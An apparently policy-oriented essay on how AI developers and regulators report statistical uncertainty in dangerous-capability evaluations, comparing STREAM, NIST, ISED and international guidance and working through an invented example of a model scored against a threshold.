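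Anthropic has had more trouble getting from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a guard band without a number. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by the employee who led the policy's revision.

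When Anthropic (2026) announced the revised policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in.

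The revised policy still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but gives less weight to the yes-or-no answer. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that considers capabilities, possible attacks and safeguards together. This approach suits uncertain evidence better because the company can strengthen safeguards gradually as the evidence changes. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company still restricted access to some biology capabilities.

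The employee's post gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to pause development if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hadn't. The employee doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result. But when a score's interval includes the threshold, a developer under that pressure can easily find a reason to conclude that the model is below it.

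A more flexible policy reduces the pressure but makes a convenient judgement harder for outsiders to detect. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* therefore recommends that an independent assessor see all the non-public data behind such decisions and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic's revised policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in certain circumstances.

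## Reporting intervals to decision-makers

The people who decide whether to release a model usually don't run the tests. A board, regulator or release committee may see only one line per test, and leaving out one figure is often enough to hide a problem.

| What to put beside the score | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Number of items | 60% of 20 items looks as solid as 60% of 500 |
| Runs per item, and how the evaluator combined them | "Solved at least once" rises with every extra attempt |
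| What the interval covers: these items, or tasks like them | The interval can be several times too narrow for the question |
| Type of interval | One score can carry a margin of 9.8 points or 19.2, depending on the convention |
| Change from the last model, with its own interval | Readers compare two overlapping bars and miss a real change |
| Threshold, and when the developer fixed it | The developer can move it after seeing the score |
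| Uncertainties left out | A token limit can lower every score without widening the interval |

The figures in the table are not hazardous to publish, because a developer can give the number of items without showing any of them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. The table's figures can go to all three. Item-by-item results are more sensitive for a weapons-related test, but a regulator needs them to check the intervals.

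### What STREAM requires

STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers much of this list. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and a model report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. These are the criteria that bear most on uncertainty:

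| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A standard error, confidence interval or similar measure, with the confidence level for any interval | The number of runs, and clearly labelled figures |
| Items | The number of items used | If the developer used only part of a test, its full size and how the developer chose the part |
| Human graders | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or a description of the disagreements if no statistic suits |
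| Autograder | Whether anyone checked it against people or another autograder | The level of agreement, or a reason for not checking |
| Human comparison group | Summary scores | Their uncertainty, and any differences from the test the model took |
| Threshold | Whether the score could be strong evidence either way | The score ranges that would count, and whether the developer fixed them before the test |

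A developer could meet most of these demands in a few sentences. But a report can get full credit for uncertainty and still mislead a committee, because STREAM doesn't require the developer to say what the interval covers.

Its own example answers illustrate the problem. In one, an invented model averages 47.3% over 10 runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same score. Dividing 8.2 by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, close to the interval's 5.2, so the interval seems to cover only run-to-run noise. The invented test has 48 questions. If each were marked right or wrong, and the model solved most of them either always or never, the margin for estimating its score on similar questions would be about 14 points.

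STREAM also doesn't call for an interval around a change. Another example shows the invented model improving from 47.3% to 52.6% with better supporting software, and labels this "+5.3pp vs baseline". The two printed intervals imply a standard error of about 3.6 points for the gain, so its 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 12.3. A committee that saw only the label would probably think the software had helped, but the interval includes zero, so it may not have.

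The next version could easily close both gaps. It could add a phrase specifying whether the interval is for the test's own items or for similar tasks, and a criterion requiring an interval for any change the report mentions.

### What model reports disclose

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to compare that spring's model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately and resolved disagreements with a third. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

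All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only the Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. No report had both the intervals and the expert scores, which a reader would need to tell whether a model had clearly beaten the experts.

Gemini's report was also the thinnest overall. For any one test, it fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, while Opus 4's report met up to 11 of 23. So one labelled interval is a poor guide to how well a developer reports its tests in general. None of the three reports gave specific findings that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

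When a report gives no interval, readers can still work out a rough one if they know the number of items. The Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. For a score near the middle of the scale, the 95% margin for similar questions would be about 17 points, and wider if some of the questions share a source.

These three reports came out before STREAM existed. The companies have since published several more generations of reports, which vary in how well they present results. Anthropic's recent cards include numerical thresholds for many tests, which are very useful to a committee. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included error margins for AISI's cyber scores, but Anthropic's discussion of the Mythos Preview virology protocols included none.

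### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance agrees that evaluators should report uncertainty, but most of it is written for the people who run the tests.

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests, for comment until the end of March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names technical staff as the main audience. The draft identifies two sources of variation that add together: the random sampling of a model's answers and the choice of test items. It also warns that prompts and test conditions "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the analysis doesn't account for, and suggests reporting "both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

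Those quotations appear in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had done more than 500 test runs on 14 models. They object that the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, with the variation on each task reported as well as the average. For instance, two models can both average 70% when one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones each time.

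That is a good reason to publish the pattern. In a misuse test, though, the unpredictable model may be the more dangerous one, because an attacker may be able to retry.

According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the broadest agreement between governments came in July 2026, when a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, including the UK and the US, completed its first guidance document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls for "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals" in a single sentence, within a list of common problems to look for when debugging a test. Elsewhere, the document recommends running each item several times, calculating how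 many items a test needs, and checking any autograder against human judgements.

It doesn't recommend one type of interval over another or cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out uplift trials, expert assessments and most of the extra problems of agentic tests. These three formats have the fewest items and people.

As a rule of thumb, the document suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune prompts on the same items that produce it. On a 24-item test, this would leave between five and seven items for the score, with a standard error of around 20 percentage points. The document adds that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. For a small test, evaluators would do better to tune prompts on other material, such as retired items, and keep the whole set for the score.

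The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is even less specific. According to a footnote in the network's document, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". All three are partly statistical. A developer can hardly show that a result is reproducible without reporting how much it varies, or that it applies outside the test without giving an interval for other tasks. But the quoted wording doesn't specify which figures to report.

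ISED is the most direct. It proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals", and it explains that the useful interval is usually the one for similar questions. Further guidance is on the way for uplift trials. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.)

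### Standard errors or 95% intervals

The network's document allows either a standard error or an interval, and the choice affects what readers conclude.

Standard errors, which Miller recommends, have the advantage of being easy to reuse. An analyst can combine two of them into the standard error of a difference, or turn one into a 95% interval if the test is large enough.

The argument for 95% intervals is that most readers treat any error bar as the range where the truth probably lies. A bar of one standard error on either side covers the true value only about 68% of the time. With three observations, such as ratings from three chemists, it does so about 58% of the time. A single ± value also can't describe an asymmetric interval, like the Wilson interval of 70% to 97% for 18 successes in 20.

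Even researchers confuse confidence intervals with standard error bars. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a chart until two averages were only just significantly different. Answers from 473 of them showed that many had serious misconceptions about how the bars relate to significance. They didn't distinguish well between the two kinds of bar, or between separate groups and repeated measurements of the same group.

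Readers often judge two scores by whether their bars touch. With 95% intervals this can hide a significant difference, as in the earlier example of models that scored 50% and 63%, but with standard errors it fails in the opposite direction. For independent scores with equal standard errors, these are the results:

| Bars | Gap at which the bars stop touching | p-value at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 2.0 standard errors | 0.16 |
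| 95% interval | 3.9 standard errors | 0.006 |

A reader who compares standard errors this way will see changes that could easily be noise. With 95% intervals, a reader can miss a real change, which is the worse mistake when the change is a new dangerous capability.

ISED's guide makes this second mistake. In its example, two models score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions, and the guide concludes from their overlapping intervals that there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. The conclusion is right in this case, because even if the higher-scoring model solved everything the other did, it would have only four extra successes, and a paired test would give p = 0.125. But the same reasoning would have missed the clear improvement in the earlier 20-item example, where the newer model gained six items and lost none.

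The guide also describes intervals slightly incorrectly. For the score of 83 out of 100, it gives 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval, and calls this the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. But the score on a second set of 100 questions would also vary by chance, so it would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time. A range for the next score would run from about 73% to 93%. A committee that took the guide literally would be too quick to conclude that a score of 91% on a new version of the test showed a real change.

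Other misreadings do less harm. In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave 120 psychology researchers and 442 psychology students six false statements about a confidence interval. Both groups endorsed more than three on average, and the researchers hardly did better than the students. One common error is to think that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, which is strictly correct only for a credible interval. But the two kinds of interval are nearly the same when the prior is vague, so a committee that makes this mistake will seldom be badly misled.

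I think the 95% interval is the better choice for a committee, with standard errors in an appendix for analysts. The change from the last model needs its own interval, so that nobody has to judge it by comparing two error bars.

### Shading, dots and stated probabilities

An interval has hard ends, although a value just outside it is almost as plausible as one just inside. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) tested alternatives in online experiments. These included gradient plots, which fade from dark at the estimate to light at the extremes, and violin plots, which are widest where the value is most plausible. People who saw these plots made judgements closer to the statistically correct ones than people who saw bar charts with error bars.

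The participants were members of the public, so the benefit might be smaller for a committee that sees such charts every month. Shading is still useful when a score is near a threshold. If the threshold line passes through the pale end of the gradient, a reader can see that a score that high is possible but unlikely. Whiskers show only whether the line falls inside or outside the interval.

In uplift trials, a narrow interval around an average can make a model look more uniformly helpful than it is. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed some people a confidence interval for the average effect of a treatment and others a wider range for individual outcomes. Those who saw the confidence interval overestimated the effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment. With ten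 people per arm, the simplest solution is to draw one dot for each person. In Reflection's trial of Kimi K3, the dots would show eight zeros, one low score and one 56, a pattern that an interval around the average of 6.6 can't show.

Another option is to state a probability, such as "a 12% chance that the true score is above the threshold". This is what a committee wants to know. The probability depends on a prior, so the evaluator has to say which one they used and show whether a reasonable alternative would change the result much.

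Words alone are a poor substitute for numerical intervals. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that people interpreted terms like "very likely" differently from the panel's definitions, even with the definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. A system card that describes a dangerous capability as "unlikely" should therefore also give the figure, or say that the word is a judgement, not a calculated result.

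### One result, reported twice

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model, Model B, can plan a kind of laboratory work. The test has 24 tasks, and the model attempts each five times. The developer gave the same tasks to the previous release, Model A. A typical summary would be:

> Planning test: Model B scored 55% (Model A: 48%). The threshold is 65%. Result: below threshold.

Every figure is correct, and a committee would probably conclude that the model has improved but is safely below the line. Here is the same result in a form that supports a decision:

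> Model B scored 55%, but its true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 72%, so the test does not rule out a rate above the 65% threshold. The 7-point rise since Model A could be noise, because the data are consistent with both no gain and a real gain of 15 points.

| | |
|---|---|
| Items | 24 separate tasks, marked pass or fail |
| Runs | 5 per task for each model; all 120 attempts per model counted |
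| Score for tasks like these | 55% (95% confidence interval 38% to 72%) |
| Score for these 24 tasks only | 55% (95% confidence interval 49% to 61%) |
| Pattern | 8 tasks solved every time, 10 sometimes, 6 never |
| Change from Model A | +7 points (95% confidence interval −2 to +15), same tasks and harness |
| Threshold | 65%, fixed before testing; ruled out only if the one-sided 95% upper bound is lower. The bound is 69%. |
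| Grading | Two specialists, unaware of which model wrote each answer, agreed on 111 of Model B's 120 (kappa 0.85); a third settled the rest |
| Not in the intervals | One prompt and one harness. 11 of the 54 failures ran out of tokens; had all 11 succeeded, the score would be 64%. The tasks may not resemble real misuse. |
| What would help | About 25 more tasks. More runs of these 24 would barely narrow the main interval. |

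An analyst can check the main figures in a few lines. Model B's success rates on the 24 tasks have a standard deviation of 41 points, so the standard error is 41/√24, or 8.4 points. With 24 tasks, the multiplier for a 95% t-interval is 2.07 rather than 1.96, which gives a margin of 17 points. To find the margin for the change between models, the analyst subtracts Model A's success rate from Model B's on each task. Those differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error is 4.1 points and the margin is 8.5 points.

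If the report gave only the interval for these 24 tasks, 49% to 61%, a committee could easily believe that the test had ruled out the capability, because the whole interval is below the threshold. STREAM would accept that interval as long as the developer labelled it as a 95% confidence interval and gave the number of runs.

Model A scored 48%, and its upper bound by the same method is 63%. The developer could therefore rule out the capability for Model A but not for Model B, even though it can't show that the two models differ. Both can be true because only Model A scored far enough below the threshold, and just barely, for a 24-task test to rule out the capability. A committee should hear both facts together, because "no longer ruled out" on its own sounds like evidence of a jump in capability.

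The difference between Model A and Model B can be described as "not distinguishable from noise", or as a 94% probability, roughly and with no strong prior view, that Model B is at least slightly better. Both descriptions fit a difference that just misses the usual standard of evidence. A developer who wanted to reassure a committee would choose the first, and a critic would choose the second. The report should also state the largest gain that fits the data, here about 15 points, because this makes it harder to mislead people with either description.

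The last row of the table shows what the committee could gain from a delay. Unlimited runs of the same 24 tasks would reduce the standard error only from 8.4 points to 7.9. With about 50 tasks and the same score, the upper bound would fall just below 65%.

### False precision and delay

One objection to reporting intervals is that they seem to account for every source of error. A range such as "38% to 72%" reflects sampling error but leaves out the effects of the prompt, the token limit and the doubtful match between the tasks and real attacks. If those errors are larger than the sampling error, the interval could give a committee false confidence.

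The narrow interval above shows that this danger is real, but a bare 55% is worse because it implies no error at all. The report should round the interval's limits to whole percentages, print the interval for the wider question first, and list the omitted errors next to it, with a number wherever one exists. In the invented report, "64% if the cut-off runs had succeeded" is more informative than a general warning that limits may have affected performance. If nobody can put a number on an error, the report should say so.

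Sometimes an interval isn't worth reporting. Three expert ratings of 3, 3 and 0 gave a 95% interval wider than the rating scale, and a committee would learn more from seeing the three ratings.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested the worry that admitting uncertainty makes people distrust results, using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly because of vague verbal statements rather than numerical ranges. The facts concerned subjects such as migration and climate, so the result may not carry over fully to weapons tests, but it gives developers little reason to leave out a range.

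The objection about delay is stronger, because evaluators often have only days between the final model and its release. Software computes the intervals in seconds once the item-by-item results exist, but a committee that sees a wide interval may ask for more testing, which can take months if it requires new tasks.

Committees don't have to wait, though, if they have already agreed what to do when a test can't rule out a capability. They can respond to a wide interval right away, for example by adding safeguards while evaluators write more tasks. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it tightened its controls based on preliminary results.

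Evaluators can also do most of the writing early. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as best practice in its glossary, and includes approving draft reports before evaluators get access to the model. For the planning test, the developer could write the whole half page in advance, with blanks for the results and a version of the opening sentences for each possible outcome. The committee could then argue about the wording, the threshold and the type of interval before anyone knew which model those choices would favour.
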